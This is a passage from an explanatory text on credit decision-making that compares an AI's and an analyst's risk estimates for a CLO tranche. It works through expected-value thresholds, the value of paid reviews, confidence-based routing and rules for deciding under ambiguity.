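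The differences between loans are more informative than the average. Officers added more value when they had learned something in the meeting, such as whether the borrower's family would help with repayment. They added less when the borrower came from their home town or when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues. They also did worse with borrowers who had loans from other lenders, because these cases are complicated and the AI handles them well.

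Human review can also add information without any new facts. LendingClub, a US online lender, randomly selected some borrowers for human review. In *Second Opinions*, Woo, Kim and Ryu (2026) compared borrowers with identical credit profiles and found that those who were reviewed paid higher interest rates. The increases helped to predict who would default, even after allowing for the rate set by the AI. Higher rates can also cause defaults, so the researchers used a funding shock in 2016 to separate the two effects. They concluded that the reviewers had mostly spotted real risk, though they think some of the increase was caution.

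### Why the results conflict

The car-loan experiment tested replacing people with an algorithm, while the slider experiment tested letting people adjust one. Someone who forecasts worse than an algorithm can still improve its forecasts if their errors are different enough from the algorithm's. The analyst in the example has larger errors but still gets 14% of the weight.

This explains much of the disagreement. The loan specialists in the coarsening experiment knew nothing that the AI didn't, so the right weight on their opinion was zero, and their independent judgments tended to reduce accuracy. The suppliers in the slider experiment knew their obscure customers personally, so their opinions deserved some weight for those customers but not for companies whose finances were public. LendingClub's reviewers fit this pattern less well, because they seem to have got something extra out of the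 same information the algorithm had. A careful reader may be able to do this when an algorithm uses its data imperfectly.

Incentives explain some of the rest. Car underwriters wanted to win deals and the Chinese loan officers had approval targets, so they sometimes departed from the algorithm for reasons other than disagreement about the risk. But human involvement doesn't have to make results worse, even in a commercial setting. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) found in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* that giving a banker at a large European savings bank the final say over AI-generated investment advice didn't reduce its quality.

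### From ordinary loans to CLO tranches

The bank can't infer much about its tranche from the size of the algorithm's advantage in car lending. Almost a quarter of the human-underwritten car loans defaulted, so an algorithm had far more failures to learn from than there are in the history of CLO tranches. The algorithms in these studies were also mostly statistical models trained on past borrowers, whereas an AI that assesses a CLO has to read a contract and simulate a waterfall.

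The human advantage may not carry over either. It was greatest when a lender dealt directly with a small, obscure borrower, but a CLO analyst never meets most of the 200 companies in the pool. Costello and colleagues say their results call into question the role of relationships in large syndicated loans, the kind that CLOs hold. An analyst is more likely to have useful private information about the CLO's manager, or about how lawyers have settled disputes over a similar clause.

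The findings on behaviour probably transfer better than the numbers. People who give too much weight to their own reading of a one-page loan application are unlikely to give it less when they read a 300-page contract. The car-loan results also suggest that people struggle when many risk factors interact, as happens in a waterfall.

None of this settles the main disagreement in the example, which is about the chance of a bad period. An experiment that lasts two months or a year can't show whether people or machines are better at estimating how often credit crises happen. The bank could therefore use the AI's model for the payments, where the analyst has little to add, and average the two views only on the chance of a bad period. The average of the AI's 8.6% and the analyst's 21.5% is about 15%, and putting that into the AI's cash-flow model gives a 14% chance of impairment. Averaging the two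 original estimates of impairment gives the same result, because the chance of a bad period is nearly all they disagree about.

### Overrides that signal trouble

Even a good procedure fails if the people following it stop using their judgment or use it badly. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Algorithm aversion is the opposite, a reluctance to rely on a machine even when it is more accurate. One officer told Chen and colleagues, "with more than ten years of experience, we have better judgement than the model."

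An analyst who never overrides the AI may have stopped checking it. Suppose one assessment in ten contains an error that a careful analyst would correct. The chance of 50 assessments in a row without such an error is about 0.5%, so an analyst who has approved 50 in a row without a change has probably missed some. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* sets out a model in which people have less reason to pay attention as the AI improves, so a person working with a very good system can do worse than one working with a weaker system. A bank can test whether analysts are still checking by occasionally planting an error in an assessment, as long as it removes the error before anyone makes a real decision.

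Overrides that always go in one direction are another bad sign. An analyst who rejects the AI's estimate only when it is bad news may be trying to get deals approved. Overrides that always raise the risk estimate may come from fear of blame. If overrides in both directions were equally likely, eight in a row would go the same way by chance less than 1% of the time. This doesn't prove bias, since the AI might be too optimistic about this type of deal. But in that case the bank should recalibrate the AI instead of leaving each analyst to correct it by feel.

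Changing how the bank pays its analysts may help, but it can have side effects. In July 2024 the Chinese lender began to judge its loan officers on the quality of their loans as well as the number. Chen and colleagues found that, after the change, officers made better use of what they learned from borrowers, and home-town ties did less damage. But algorithm aversion did more harm than before, perhaps because officers who had more to lose from a bad loan trusted their own judgment even more.

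## Acting, declining or paying for more checking

If the bank bases its decision on a single probability, whether the AI's 8%, the analyst's 20% or an average of the two, it still needs a rule for turning that number into an action. The simplest cautious rule is never to act on an assessment that nobody can verify, whatever the probability.

### The blanket rule

Written out as an argument, the rule goes like this:

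1. Nobody can verify the 8% before the offer closes.
2. A bank should not risk money on a claim that nobody has verified.
3. Buying the tranche risks money on such a claim, and declining does not.
4. So the bank should decline.

The first premise is true, and the second can reasonably be defended. The bank loses more than five times as much by buying a bad tranche as it forgoes by refusing a good one. It also seems fair to put the burden of proof on whoever wants to spend the bank's money.

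If sellers know that a bank buys every tranche its AI rates at an 8% chance of impairment, they have a reason to design deals that get that rating. Suppose a fifth of the tranches rated at 8% come from such sellers and have a true chance of 50%, while the rest are rated correctly. The average risk is then 0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 50% = 16.4%, which is above break-even, so a bank that bought them all would lose money on average. A bank that refuses every unverified claim can't be exploited this way.

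But these points don't justify a ban. The break-even probability already accounts for the unequal losses, since it would be 50% if the gain and the loss were the same size. Refusing at 8% because losses are larger than gains counts the same fact twice. A burden of proof also needs a standard, which at these stakes is an 84.2% chance that the tranche performs. The danger from sellers is a good reason to raise the estimate from 8% to 16.4% or to check more carefully, but a bank can do either without refusing everything.

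The third premise is the weakest, because a bank that declines is also relying on an unverified claim, that the risk is above 15.8%. The premise also leaves out the cost of declining, which is €0.74m on average if the AI is right. The second premise would rule out the analyst's 20% as well as the AI's assessment. No lender can verify that a borrower will repay, so a bank that applied this premise consistently would have to stop lending.

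Financial law requires less than the blanket rule. ESMA's *Article 5 Due-diligence requirements for institutional investors* requires institutional investors in the EU to verify a list of facts before they hold a securitised position. The UK's equivalent, the FCA's *SECN 4.2 Before holding a securitisation position*, requires an assessment that lets the investor judge the risks. The requirement to verify covers facts about the deal, which an investor can look up. In June, Agence Europe's *EU co-legislators hold first interinstitutional negotiations on revision of EU securitisation framework* (2026) reported that negotiators saw possible agreement on a targeted easing of the EU duties.

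The EU's rule for insurers comes closest to the blanket rule. Insurers may invest only in assets whose risks they can properly identify, measure and manage, according to EIOPA's *Prudent person principle*. An insurer that can't explain where its 8% came from would struggle to meet that standard. But measuring a risk can't require confirming the forecast, because then insurers could never buy a corporate bond. Supervisors' guidelines in *The prudent person principle and the system of governance* (2015) add that an insurer should not depend solely on information from third parties such as rating agencies. That seems to rule out buying an asset on a vendor's AI estimate alone, but to allow using the estimate alongside the insurer's own indicators.

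### The expected-value rule

The alternative is to choose the option with the highest expected value. For the tranche, that means buying if the probability of loss is below the 15.8% break-even. For any purchase that gains *G* if it performs and loses *L* if it doesn't, the break-even probability is *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*).

The rule often means acting against the more likely outcome. The analyst estimates that the tranche has an 80% chance of performing, but the bank should still decline it. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a large credit card payment that a bank may be right to refuse even if it is probably legitimate.

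Elkan also warns that it is easy to measure opportunity costs from the wrong baseline. The cost table for a well-known set of German loan data assigns 5 to lending to a bad customer, 1 to turning away a good one, and 0 to lending to a good customer or turning away a bad one. But turning a customer away leaves the bank with the same money whether the customer was good or bad, so both refusals should have the same cost. Elkan recommends measuring every option against the bank's position before the decision.

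In the German table, the slip distorts the totals more than the decisions. It does more harm when a deal team counts the missed profit twice, by crediting buying with the €1.5m gain and also charging declining €1.5m for missing it. Buying then looks better whenever 3 × (1 − *p*) is more than 8*p*. This raises the threshold from 15.8% to 27.3%, so the team would buy even at the analyst's figure of 20%.

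### A third choice at a price

In 1970 the computer scientist C. K. Chow worked out when a machine that recognises patterns, such as printed characters, should withhold an answer. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) state Chow's rule in a general form in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*. Withholding an answer carries a fixed penalty. The machine finds the answer with the lowest expected loss and withholds it if that loss is greater than the penalty.

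If the bank refuses to decide, another buyer gets the tranche. If it buys when the chance of impairment is 8%, its expected loss from being wrong is 0.08 × €8m, or €0.64m. It should therefore hire a perfect reviewer if one were available for €0.1m, and the same is true for any chance of impairment between 1.25% and 93%.

Real reviewers make mistakes, and a bank should count the losses from those mistakes as part of the cost of a review. Doctors face the same problem with medical tests. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease, based on the reliability and risks of the test and the benefits and risks of the treatment. Below the lower threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. Between them, the doctor should test and use the result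 to decide whether to treat.

### Whether to review the tranche

Suppose a specialist offers to review the deal for €0.1m. The specialist flags 70% of tranches that will be impaired and 10% of those that will perform. The bank declines the tranche if the specialist flags it and buys it otherwise.

A good tranche passes 90% of the time and earns €1.5m. A bad one slips through 30% of the time and loses €8m. The bank pays the fee either way, so the expected value in millions of euros is

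(1 − *p*) × 0.9 × 1.5 − *p* × 0.3 × 8 − 0.1 = 1.25 − 3.75*p*.

Declining is worth zero, so reviewing beats it when *p* is below 1.25 ÷ 3.75, or 33.3%. Reviewing beats buying outright when 1.25 − 3.75*p* is more than 1.5 − 9.5*p*, which simplifies to 5.75*p* > 0.25, or *p* above 4.3%.

| Chance of impairment | Buy now | Decline | Review first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | +€1.22m | 0 | +€1.14m | Buy |
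| 8% (AI) | +€0.74m | 0 | +€0.95m | Review |
| 14% (simple average) | +€0.17m | 0 | +€0.73m | Review |
| 20% (analyst) | −€0.40m | 0 | +€0.50m | Review |
| 40% | −€2.30m | 0 | −€0.25m | Decline |

The AI's estimate and the analyst's are on opposite sides of break-even, but both estimates, and every weighted average of them, are well inside the range where reviewing is best. The credit committee can therefore order the review without deciding which estimate to trust.

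With either estimate, the bank would also decline after a flag and buy after a pass. Starting from 8%, a flag raises the chance of impairment to 38% and a pass lowers it to 2.8%. Starting from 20%, the figures are 64% and 7.7%.

When this review is available, refusing outright is the best policy only if tranches like this one fail more than a third of the time. A bank that follows the blanket rule in effect assumes that they do, which nobody has verified.

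### When information is worth paying for

The review is valuable only because its result can change the decision. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in 1967, and the philosopher Frank Ramsey had sketched it in the 1920s. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* explains that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, and raises it if there is any chance that the information will affect the choice. This is because someone who waits can pick the best action for each possible result, or still pick the same action whatever the result, which is all that someone who decides now can do.

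By this test, the lawyer's opinion on the disputed clause may be worth nothing, even though the clause is the most prominent doubt in the assessment. The AI's 8% came from a risk of 6% on the favourable reading and 11% on the other. Both are below the 15.8% threshold, so a bank that trusts the AI buys whatever the lawyer finds. If the clause changes the analyst's 20% estimate in the same proportion, the risk is 15% on the favourable reading and 27.5% on the other. The favourable reading would then justify a purchase worth €75,000 on average. That reading has a 60% chance of being right, so the opinion is worth up to €45,000.

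Skyrms points out that the theorem assumes, among other things, that the decision-maker will learn correctly from the result and then choose the best action. It also assumes that getting the information doesn't spoil the thing being checked. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure. A bank might similarly lose a tranche if its request for a review led the seller to offer it to someone else.

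### A costlier or weaker review

At the AI's estimate of the probability, the bank should pay up to €0.31m for the review, and at the analyst's, up to €0.60m. A fee above €0.76m is too high at any probability. These limits shrink in proportion to the purchase, so a €0.1m review is never worthwhile for a purchase of less than about €2.6m of the tranche.

The quality of the review matters more:

| Review | Range where reviewing is best | On the AI's 8% | On the analyst's 20% |
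|---|---|---|---|
| Costs €0.1m, catches 70%, wrongly flags 10% | 4.3% to 33.3% | Review | Review |
| The same, but costs €0.4m | 9.6% to 25.3% | Buy | Review |
| Costs €0.1m, catches 70%, wrongly flags 30% | 9.1% to 27.5% | Buy | Review |
| Costs €0.1m, catches 50%, wrongly flags 10% | 6.0% to 23.4% | Review | Review |
| Costs €0.1m, catches 40%, wrongly flags 20% | 11.4% to 18.3% | Buy | Decline |

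In the last row the original dispute returns in full, and the bank has to decide how much weight each estimate deserves.

The 70% figure is the one to question, because most of the tranche's risk comes from the chance of a bad period, and a specialist who examines contracts and loans can't predict a recession. The specialist can find defects in the deal itself, such as loans listed twice, a badly drafted test or a pool full of weak borrowers.

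Suppose the specialist catches 70% of the failures that come from such defects but flags only 10% of other failures, the same rate as for good tranches. If half of all failures come from defects, the overall catch rate is 40%, and reviewing is best between 7.5% and 20.3%, which only just includes both estimates. If a quarter of failures come from defects, the catch rate falls to 25% and the range narrows to 11.6% to 17.0%, which includes neither estimate.

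So the AI and the analyst agree only if defects cause about half of failures or more. In the simple model of the pool, where a bad period nearly always ruins the tranche, defects would cause a far smaller share of failures. Before paying, the bank should ask the specialist what kinds of failure the review has caught in the past. A review of the economy's prospects would address the right question, but few people could honestly claim a 70% catch rate for it.

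### When the offer closes first

If the offer will certainly close before the specialist can finish, paying for more checking is no longer an option. The bank is back to buying below 15.8% and declining above it, so it has to settle the dispute after all.

Often the bank doesn't know whether the offer will last. If it starts the review, it pays the fee and risks losing the tranche. On the AI's figure, the review beats buying now only if the offer has at least an 80% chance of surviving. On the analyst's figure, a 17% chance is enough, because the bank would otherwise decline, so it loses only the fee if the offer lapses. A bank that leans towards buying therefore has much more to lose from delay. It should also be wary if the tranche is still for sale a week later, since other buyers may have examined it and declined.

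The bank could pay the seller to hold the offer open until the review is finished. Compared with deciding immediately, the review adds €0.21m on the AI's figure and €0.50m on the analyst's, so the bank could pay up to that much. It could also order a quicker review that finishes before the offer expires. At both 8% and 20%, a review that costs €50,000, catches half of the bad tranches and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones is still better than buying or declining without one.

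### Routing many assessments

A bank whose AI produces hundreds of assessments a month can't work through each one like this. It can sort them automatically, acting on the high-confidence assessments and sending the doubtful ones to people. This is called confidence-based routing, and it applies Chow's rule on a large scale.

Chow's rule requires the bank to put a cost on each referral, which can be hard to do. Franc and colleagues describe two alternatives. A bank can set the error rate it will tolerate among the cases the system handles alone, then let the system handle as many as possible. Or it can set the share of cases the system must handle alone and minimise the error rate among them. They prove that, if the probabilities are right, all three approaches lead to the same kind of rule, which ranks cases by expected loss and refers those above a cut-off.

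A bank can meet a target for its average error and still make bad decisions. Suppose 60 tranches have a 4% chance of impairment and 40 have a 19% chance. The average is 10%, well below break-even, so a bank with a 10% target could buy all 100. But the riskier 40 would lose an average of €0.3m each, or about €12m in total. The bank should apply the threshold to each tranche separately.

If reviewers are scarce, the bank should send them the tranches nearest to break-even. With the original €0.1m review, checking a tranche at 14% adds €0.56m compared with the best immediate decision, and checking one at 20% adds €0.50m. The gain is €0.21m at 8% and only €0.13m at 30%. The 30% tranche is the riskiest of the four, but the bank can avoid that risk at no cost by declining it.

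In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) built a small model for this kind of sorting. Given a question and another model's answer, it estimates the chance that the answer is correct. They trained it on 32,419 answers from seven models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, across 20 benchmarks. On new questions, it distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.61 for the answering models' own stated confidence.

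In a financial example, they sorted 1,930 answers into three groups:

| Group | Share of answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 30% | 95.3% |
| Verify | 11% | 72.9% |
| Unreliable | 59% | 12.1% |

In the reliable group, 27 of the 571 answers were wrong, an error rate of 4.7%. If each wrong answer represented an impaired tranche, that rate would be almost exactly at the threshold between buying and reviewing. The middle group would be worth reviewing, and the bank should refuse the last group outright.

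However, the test contained no financial work. The 1,930 answers came from nine general benchmarks on subjects such as science, factual recall and olympiad mathematics. The tool's full set of benchmarks included one with professional finance questions, but it was not used in the financial example. The AUC on that benchmark was 0.78, based on only 78 answers. Hayes and colleagues calculate that costs would fall from $96,500 to about $60,000, but they assumed both the review costs and the junior analyst's 75% accuracy.

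The 95.3% may be too favourable even for general questions. Only 905 answers in the main held-out test came from the nine benchmarks, so some of the 1,930 may have been in the tool's training data. In a separate held-out test on three models, the tool could pass only 14% to 21% of answers while keeping errors to 5%.

A CLO assessment also differs from a benchmark answer. The tool reads at most 1,500 characters of a question and 800 of an answer, and a contract is far longer. An 8% forecast can't be marked right or wrong on its own, as a benchmark answer can. The tool might still help with lines in the assessment that have correct answers, such as the level at which a test fails.

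A bank that wants to use the tool for those lines should first test it on its own past deals. Hayes and colleagues found that the tool's probabilities were off by an average of 26 percentage points on four models it had not seen in training. A correction fitted to 100 labelled answers cut the error to between 6 and 8 points. A bank can easily collect 100 contract terms with known answers, but not 100 resolved tranches.

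A bank that relies only on the AI's confidence can also miss novel cases, which are unlike anything in the training data. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes these from ambiguous cases, where similar inputs have led to different outcomes. A model may give a middling probability for an ambiguous case, but it can be confidently wrong about a novel one. The paper describes a separate filter that compares each case with the training data before it reaches the model. The bank could similarly send the first deal with a new kind of loan or clause to a person, even if the AI's risk estimate is only 2%.

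### Signs that the rule isn't working

If reviews never change a decision, the bank gains nothing by paying for them. With the original review, the specialist should flag about 15% of tranches if their average risk is 8%, and about 22% if their average risk is 20%. Even at the 15% rate, 20 passes in a row would happen only about 4% of the time. Such a run may mean that the specialist has stopped looking carefully, or that the bank is sending deals too safe to need a review.

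The result is worse if the specialist raises flags and the committee buys anyway. On the AI's figure, the €0.10m fee reduces the value of the purchase from €0.74m to €0.64m, and nothing else changes. Committees may order such reviews to protect themselves in case the deal goes wrong. Before ordering a review, the bank can write down what it will do after a flag and after a pass. If both answers are the same, it should skip the review.

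People can also move the threshold to fit a deal they want. Suppose the final estimate is 17%, just above break-even. Someone then argues that the tranche will bring in other business, so the gain should be €1.7m. The threshold rises to 1.7 ÷ 9.7, or 17.5%, and the deal passes. The argument may be true, but the bank should then apply it to every similar deal, including those it has already refused. A cut in the seller's price is different, because it changes what the bank stands to gain regardless of anyone's opinion of the deal.

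If the threshold is fixed, there may be pressure to adjust the estimates instead, much as car-loan underwriters approved loans just under the line where stricter rules began. The bank can check its records for this. Suppose 13 recent estimates fell between 14.0% and 17.6%, and 12 of them were below the midpoint of 15.8%. If estimates were equally likely to fall on either side, a split at least that favourable to buying would happen by chance about 0.2% of the time. The assumed catch rate of a review needs the same scrutiny, because raising it from 40% to 70% on paper is an easy way to justify another review of a deal the bank should refuse.

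## Rules for when no single probability is trusted

An expected-value calculation needs one probability. The bank could average the AI's 8% and the analyst's 20%, but the credit committee may doubt that anyone knows enough to defend 14%. It may prefer to say only that the risk lies between 8% and 20%.

A range of probabilities is often enough to make a decision. If the range ran from 8% to 14%, buying the tranche would have a positive expected value throughout, so the bank could buy. The decision is harder when the range straddles the 15.8% break-even and no useful review is available. Economists and statisticians have proposed several rules for this case, which lead to different decisions about the tranche.

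### Where a defensible range comes from

In 1997 Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi lost $83m because its own model had overvalued a portfolio of interest-rate swaps and options. Cont, in *Model uncertainty and its impact on the pricing of derivative instruments* (2006), cites this loss and proposes a way to measure such uncertainty in money:

1. Choose benchmark instruments that trade often enough to have reliable prices.
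2. Collect models that reproduce those prices, at least to within the gap between buyers' bids and sellers' offers.
3. Use each model to value the instrument that has no reliable price.
4. Subtract the lowest value from the highest.

Cont tried this with two models of a share price, one with sudden jumps and one without. Both gave the same prices for all the benchmark call options, which are rights to buy the share at a fixed price. But for a call that becomes worthless if the share price reaches a set barrier, one model gave a price of 2.73 and the other 1.63. The difference was 40% of the higher price, and no one could tell from the benchmark prices which model was better.

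*Robust option pricing with volatility term structure* (2023) explains that adding benchmarks should narrow the range because fewer models can fit them all. The bank might require every model to reproduce the prices of the pool's loans and of the deal's senior tranche. But it should not use the default probabilities from such models in its break-even calculation, because market prices include a reward for bearing risk, and a model fitted to them will usually overstate the chance of default. The bank can still measure the range by subtracting the lowest value from the highest. On its own two estimates, the expected value of buying runs from −€0.40m to +€0.74m, a spread of €1.14m, or 5.7% of the purchase.

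Stress cases are another source. The bank changes an assumption, such as the chance of a bad period, and reruns the model. It is hard to know where to stop. Even six calm five-year periods in a row would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a 39% chance of a bad period, which implies a risk of impairment of about 36%. If the bank includes every case that the record can't rule out, a cautious rule will lead it to refuse almost every mezzanine tranche. Each stress case therefore needs its own justification, such as an equally bad past period.

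The range in the example comes from disagreement between assessors, who can differ widely even when data are plentiful. In *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, Gilboa and Marinacci (2011) entered the same details for a 70-year-old smoker into five online heart-disease risk calculators and got answers from 25% to 53%. Medical researchers can study many separate patients, whereas financial crises are few and one may help cause the next.

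The range between two estimates is also unreliable. If each assessor is equally likely to be too high or too low, and their errors are independent, the truth lies between the two estimates only half the time. With five such assessors, it lies between the lowest and highest estimates about 94% of the time. Shared errors reduce both figures. The bank should therefore not rely on the true risk being between the two estimates of 8% and 20%.

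### Why unknown odds feel different

Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) describes two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. The player knows that one urn holds exactly 50 of each colour but knows nothing about the mix in the other. The player wins $100 for correctly naming the colour of a ball drawn at random.

Most people don't mind which colour they bet on in either urn, but for either colour they would rather draw from the urn with the known 50-50 mix. No single probability can explain this. Someone who prefers the known urn when betting on red seems to think that red has less than a 50% chance in the unknown urn. Preferring the known urn when betting on black implies that black also has less than a 50% chance there. Both can't be true, because the two chances have to add up to 100%.

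Ellsberg attributed the preference to ambiguity, a quality of information that depends on its amount, type, reliability and unanimity. Ambiguity can be high even when information is plentiful, particularly if the evidence conflicts. Many people Ellsberg described act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates, though they do not actually expect the worst.

A credit committee may behave in the same way. Suppose everyone accepts that one tranche has a 14% risk, while the estimates for another are 8% and 20%. If the two estimates are weighted equally, both purchases have an expected value of €0.17m, but a committee might well buy the first and refuse the second. The bank needs to know whether this is sensible caution or a mistake.

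### Judging by the worst case

The most cautious of the well-known rules comes from Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989). Let *C* be the set of probabilities that the decision-maker takes seriously. The value of an action is

min over *P* in *C* of E*ₚ*[*u*],

where E*ₚ*[*u*] is the action's expected utility if *P* is right. The rule chooses the action with the highest such minimum. To keep any caution about ambiguity separate from ordinary dislike of risk, utility here is simply money.

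The minimum expected value of buying the tranche is −€0.40m, at the analyst's probability of 20%. Declining is worth zero at every probability, so the bank declines. It would also refuse a smaller purchase, since buying €10m of the tranche has a minimum expected value of −€0.20m.

The rule explains why people prefer the known urn in Ellsberg's experiment. In the worst case, the unknown urn holds no balls of the colour the player has named, so a bet on it is worth nothing, compared with $50 for a bet on the known urn.

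For a simple purchase, only the top of the range matters, so the bank would still decline if the AI had said 1%, or if ten other assessors had agreed with it. Gilboa and Marinacci acknowledge that the rule can look "almost paranoid". Whoever sets the top of the range makes the decision. If the top is 15%, the worst case from buying is +€0.08m and the bank buys, but at 17% it is −€0.12m and the bank declines. Asking more people for estimates can raise the top but never lower it, so a bank that consults widely will refuse more deals than one that doesn't.

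They reply that the set *C* need not contain every probability that fits the evidence. A bank that is less worried by what it doesn't know may use a narrower set. That makes the rule less extreme but leaves open how narrow the set should be. A better safeguard is to decide which models and assessors to include before anyone knows their estimates.

Assuming the worst makes more sense when somebody else can influence the odds. In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) criticize ambiguity aversion but accept it as a rational response to an opponent who can do this. They think people learn the habit in such situations and then misapply it to an urn that nobody has rigged. A seller who chooses which tranches to offer is such an opponent, so the worst case is a reasonable guide to hidden defects in a pool. It is a less reasonable guide to the next recession, which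 the AI and the analyst mostly disagree about.

### Minimising regret

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed a different rule in 1951, which is to pick the action whose largest regret is smallest. An action's regret at a given probability is the expected value of the best available action minus the expected value of the action itself.

| Action | Regret if 8% is right | Regret if 20% is right | Largest regret |
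|---|---|---|---|
| Buy €20m | 0 | €0.40m | €0.40m |
| Decline | €0.74m | 0 | €0.74m |
| Buy €13m | €0.26m | €0.26m | €0.26m |

If the choice is all or nothing, the bank buys. If it can buy any share *x* of the €20m, the regrets are (1 − *x*) × 0.74 at 8% and *x* × 0.40 at 20%. They are equal when *x* is 0.74 ÷ 1.14, or 65%, so the bank buys €13m. Unlike the worst-case rule, this rule counts a missed profit as a cost.

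The bank has to apply the rule to the two estimates, not directly to the two outcomes. If it considers only whether the tranche performs, the regret is €8m for buying a tranche that fails and €1.5m for declining one that performs. The bank would then decline, or buy about €3.2m if it could split the purchase. It would do the same if both assessors had put the risk at 1%, because this version doesn't use their estimates. Ellsberg noted that people usually prescribe such rules for complete ignorance, but the bank has two informed estimates.

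A more serious problem is that the answer depends on which other options are available. Suppose the bank could also sign a mirror contract, which gains whatever the purchase loses and vice versa. The contract has an expected value of −€0.74m at 8% and +€0.40m at 20%. The best option at 20% is now worth €0.40m instead of zero, so the largest regret from buying doubles to €0.80m. The largest regret is still €0.74m from declining, and it is €1.48m from signing the mirror contract. Declining now has the smallest maximum regret, so the bank switches from buying to declining, even though it wouldn't sign the mirror contract.

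A defender of the regret rule can say that regret should depend on what the bank could have done instead. This is fair if the mirror contract is a realistic alternative, but the rule then lets a deal team change the decision by adding an option to the list. The committee should fix the list in advance and include only actions the bank has the authority and means to take.

### Weighting the best and worst cases

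Also in 1951, the economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested a compromise between optimism and pessimism. In the version for sets of probabilities, the value of an action is

*a* × (lowest expected value) + (1 − *a*) × (highest expected value),

where *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures pessimism. At 1 this is the worst-case rule. For the tranche it gives −0.40*a* + 0.74(1 − *a*), or 0.74 − 1.14*a*, so the bank declines once the worst case gets more than 65% of the weight.

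When the bank can only buy or decline, this rule works like using a single probability. A 50% weight on the worst case gives the same answer as a 14% risk. The two methods can differ when the bank can also take the other side of the contract. With *a* at 70%, buying is worth −€0.06m and the mirror contract −€0.40m, so the bank refuses both. A bank using a single probability would want one or the other unless its estimate were exactly at break-even.

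The rule doesn't specify *a*. It also uses only the lowest and highest estimates, so nine assessors at 8% and one at 20% give the same result as one of each. Gilboa and Marinacci report that the rule has been surprisingly hard to justify from axioms. In one formal version with a finite number of possible states, the only weights allowed are 0 and 1. The rule's advantage is simplicity, since a board can set *a* once and auditors can check that everyone used it. But a board that can agree on *a* could probably agree on a probability, which is easier to compare with outcomes later.

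### A smoother kind of caution

A bank may believe that one estimate is more credible than the other and still dislike the disagreement. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, separate these two attitudes. Their rule gives each probability a weight, *μ*, for how credible it is. It then passes each expected value through a curve, φ, before averaging:

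value of an action = Σ *μᵢ* × φ(expected value at probability *i*).

If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary averaging. If it bends downwards, a bad expected value hurts more than an equally good one helps. A convenient choice is

φ(*x*) = −(1 ÷ α) × e^(−α*x*),

where a larger α means more aversion to ambiguity. As α approaches zero the rule becomes expected value at the average probability, and as α grows without limit it becomes the worst-case rule.

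With equal weights and *x* in millions of euros, buying beats declining as long as

½e^(−0.74α) + ½e^(0.40α) < 1.

The two sides are equal when α is about 1.1 per €1m, and above that the bank declines. A bank with an α of 1.1 would pay about €0.47m to avoid a deal whose expected value is equally likely to be +€1m or −€1m. That would be extremely cautious for a bank with hundreds of millions in capital, so most banks using this rule should buy the tranche.

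If the bank can buy part of the full amount, the best purchase shrinks gradually as α rises. The best share is 0.54 ÷ α, up to the full amount, so at an α of 1.1 the bank would buy about €9.8m instead of nothing. Some purchase is always worthwhile if the average expected value is positive, although a very cautious bank would buy only a little.

The bank needs the weights *μ* to use the rule. If it can defend equal weights on 8% and 20%, it can also defend 14%, and then it seems to have little reason to use anything but expected value. Klibanoff and colleagues answer that a guess about which expert is right is less reliable than the known odds of a lottery, so someone may reasonably be more careful with it. They also criticise the worst-case rule for mixing information with attitude to ambiguity. If a bank widens its range of probabilities, an outsider can't tell whether it knows less or has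 become more cautious. The difference matters because more research can fix a lack of knowledge, while only the board can change the bank's appetite for ambiguity.

Denti and Pomatto (2022) showed that an observer can recover the rule's weights and curve from the choices of a person who believes that data could eventually reveal the true probabilities. A bank might believe this about car loans but would struggle to believe it about five-year credit crises.

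### Doubting one model

Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed robust control in economics for someone who has one main model and suspects that it is slightly wrong. As Gilboa and Marinacci set it out, the value of an action is

min over *P* of { E*ₚ*[*u*] + θ × *R*(*P*‖*Q*) }.

*Q* is the main model and *P* is any alternative. *R* is relative entropy, which measures how far *P* is from *Q*, and θ is the penalty on that distance. A high θ means the bank trusts its model. If the bank starts from the AI's 8%, it buys when θ is above about €6.7 million and declines when θ is lower.

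A number like 6.7 is hard for a credit committee to interpret. *Quantifying the Model Risk Inherent in the Calibration and Recalibration* (2018) describes a clearer version by Paul Glasserman and Xingbo Xu. The bank sets a limit on relative entropy and uses the worst case among all the models within it. The relative entropy from the AI's 8% is 0.033 for the break-even probability and 0.071 for the analyst's 20%. The bank therefore buys if its limit is below 0.033.

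A bank needs about 90 resolved cases to distinguish an 8% risk from one near break-even. If it has fewer and sets its budget by what its own data can rule out, it will decline this tranche and most like it. Robust control therefore works best when the main model has been tested on plenty of data and the remaining doubts are small.

### Staying put unless every estimate agrees

Truman Bewley proposed in 1986 that people may be unable to rank some options. One option is better than another only if it has a higher expected value at every probability in the range. Otherwise the decision-maker stays with the status quo.

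A bank that doesn't own the tranche would therefore decline it. But suppose the bank already bought it at face value, and someone now offers face value for it. The bank would sell under the worst-case rule, because holding could have an expected value of −€0.40m. It would keep the tranche under Bewley's rule, because selling is better at a probability of 20% but worse at 8%. Under that rule, it would sell only for more than 103.7% of face value, above which selling is better even if the AI is right.

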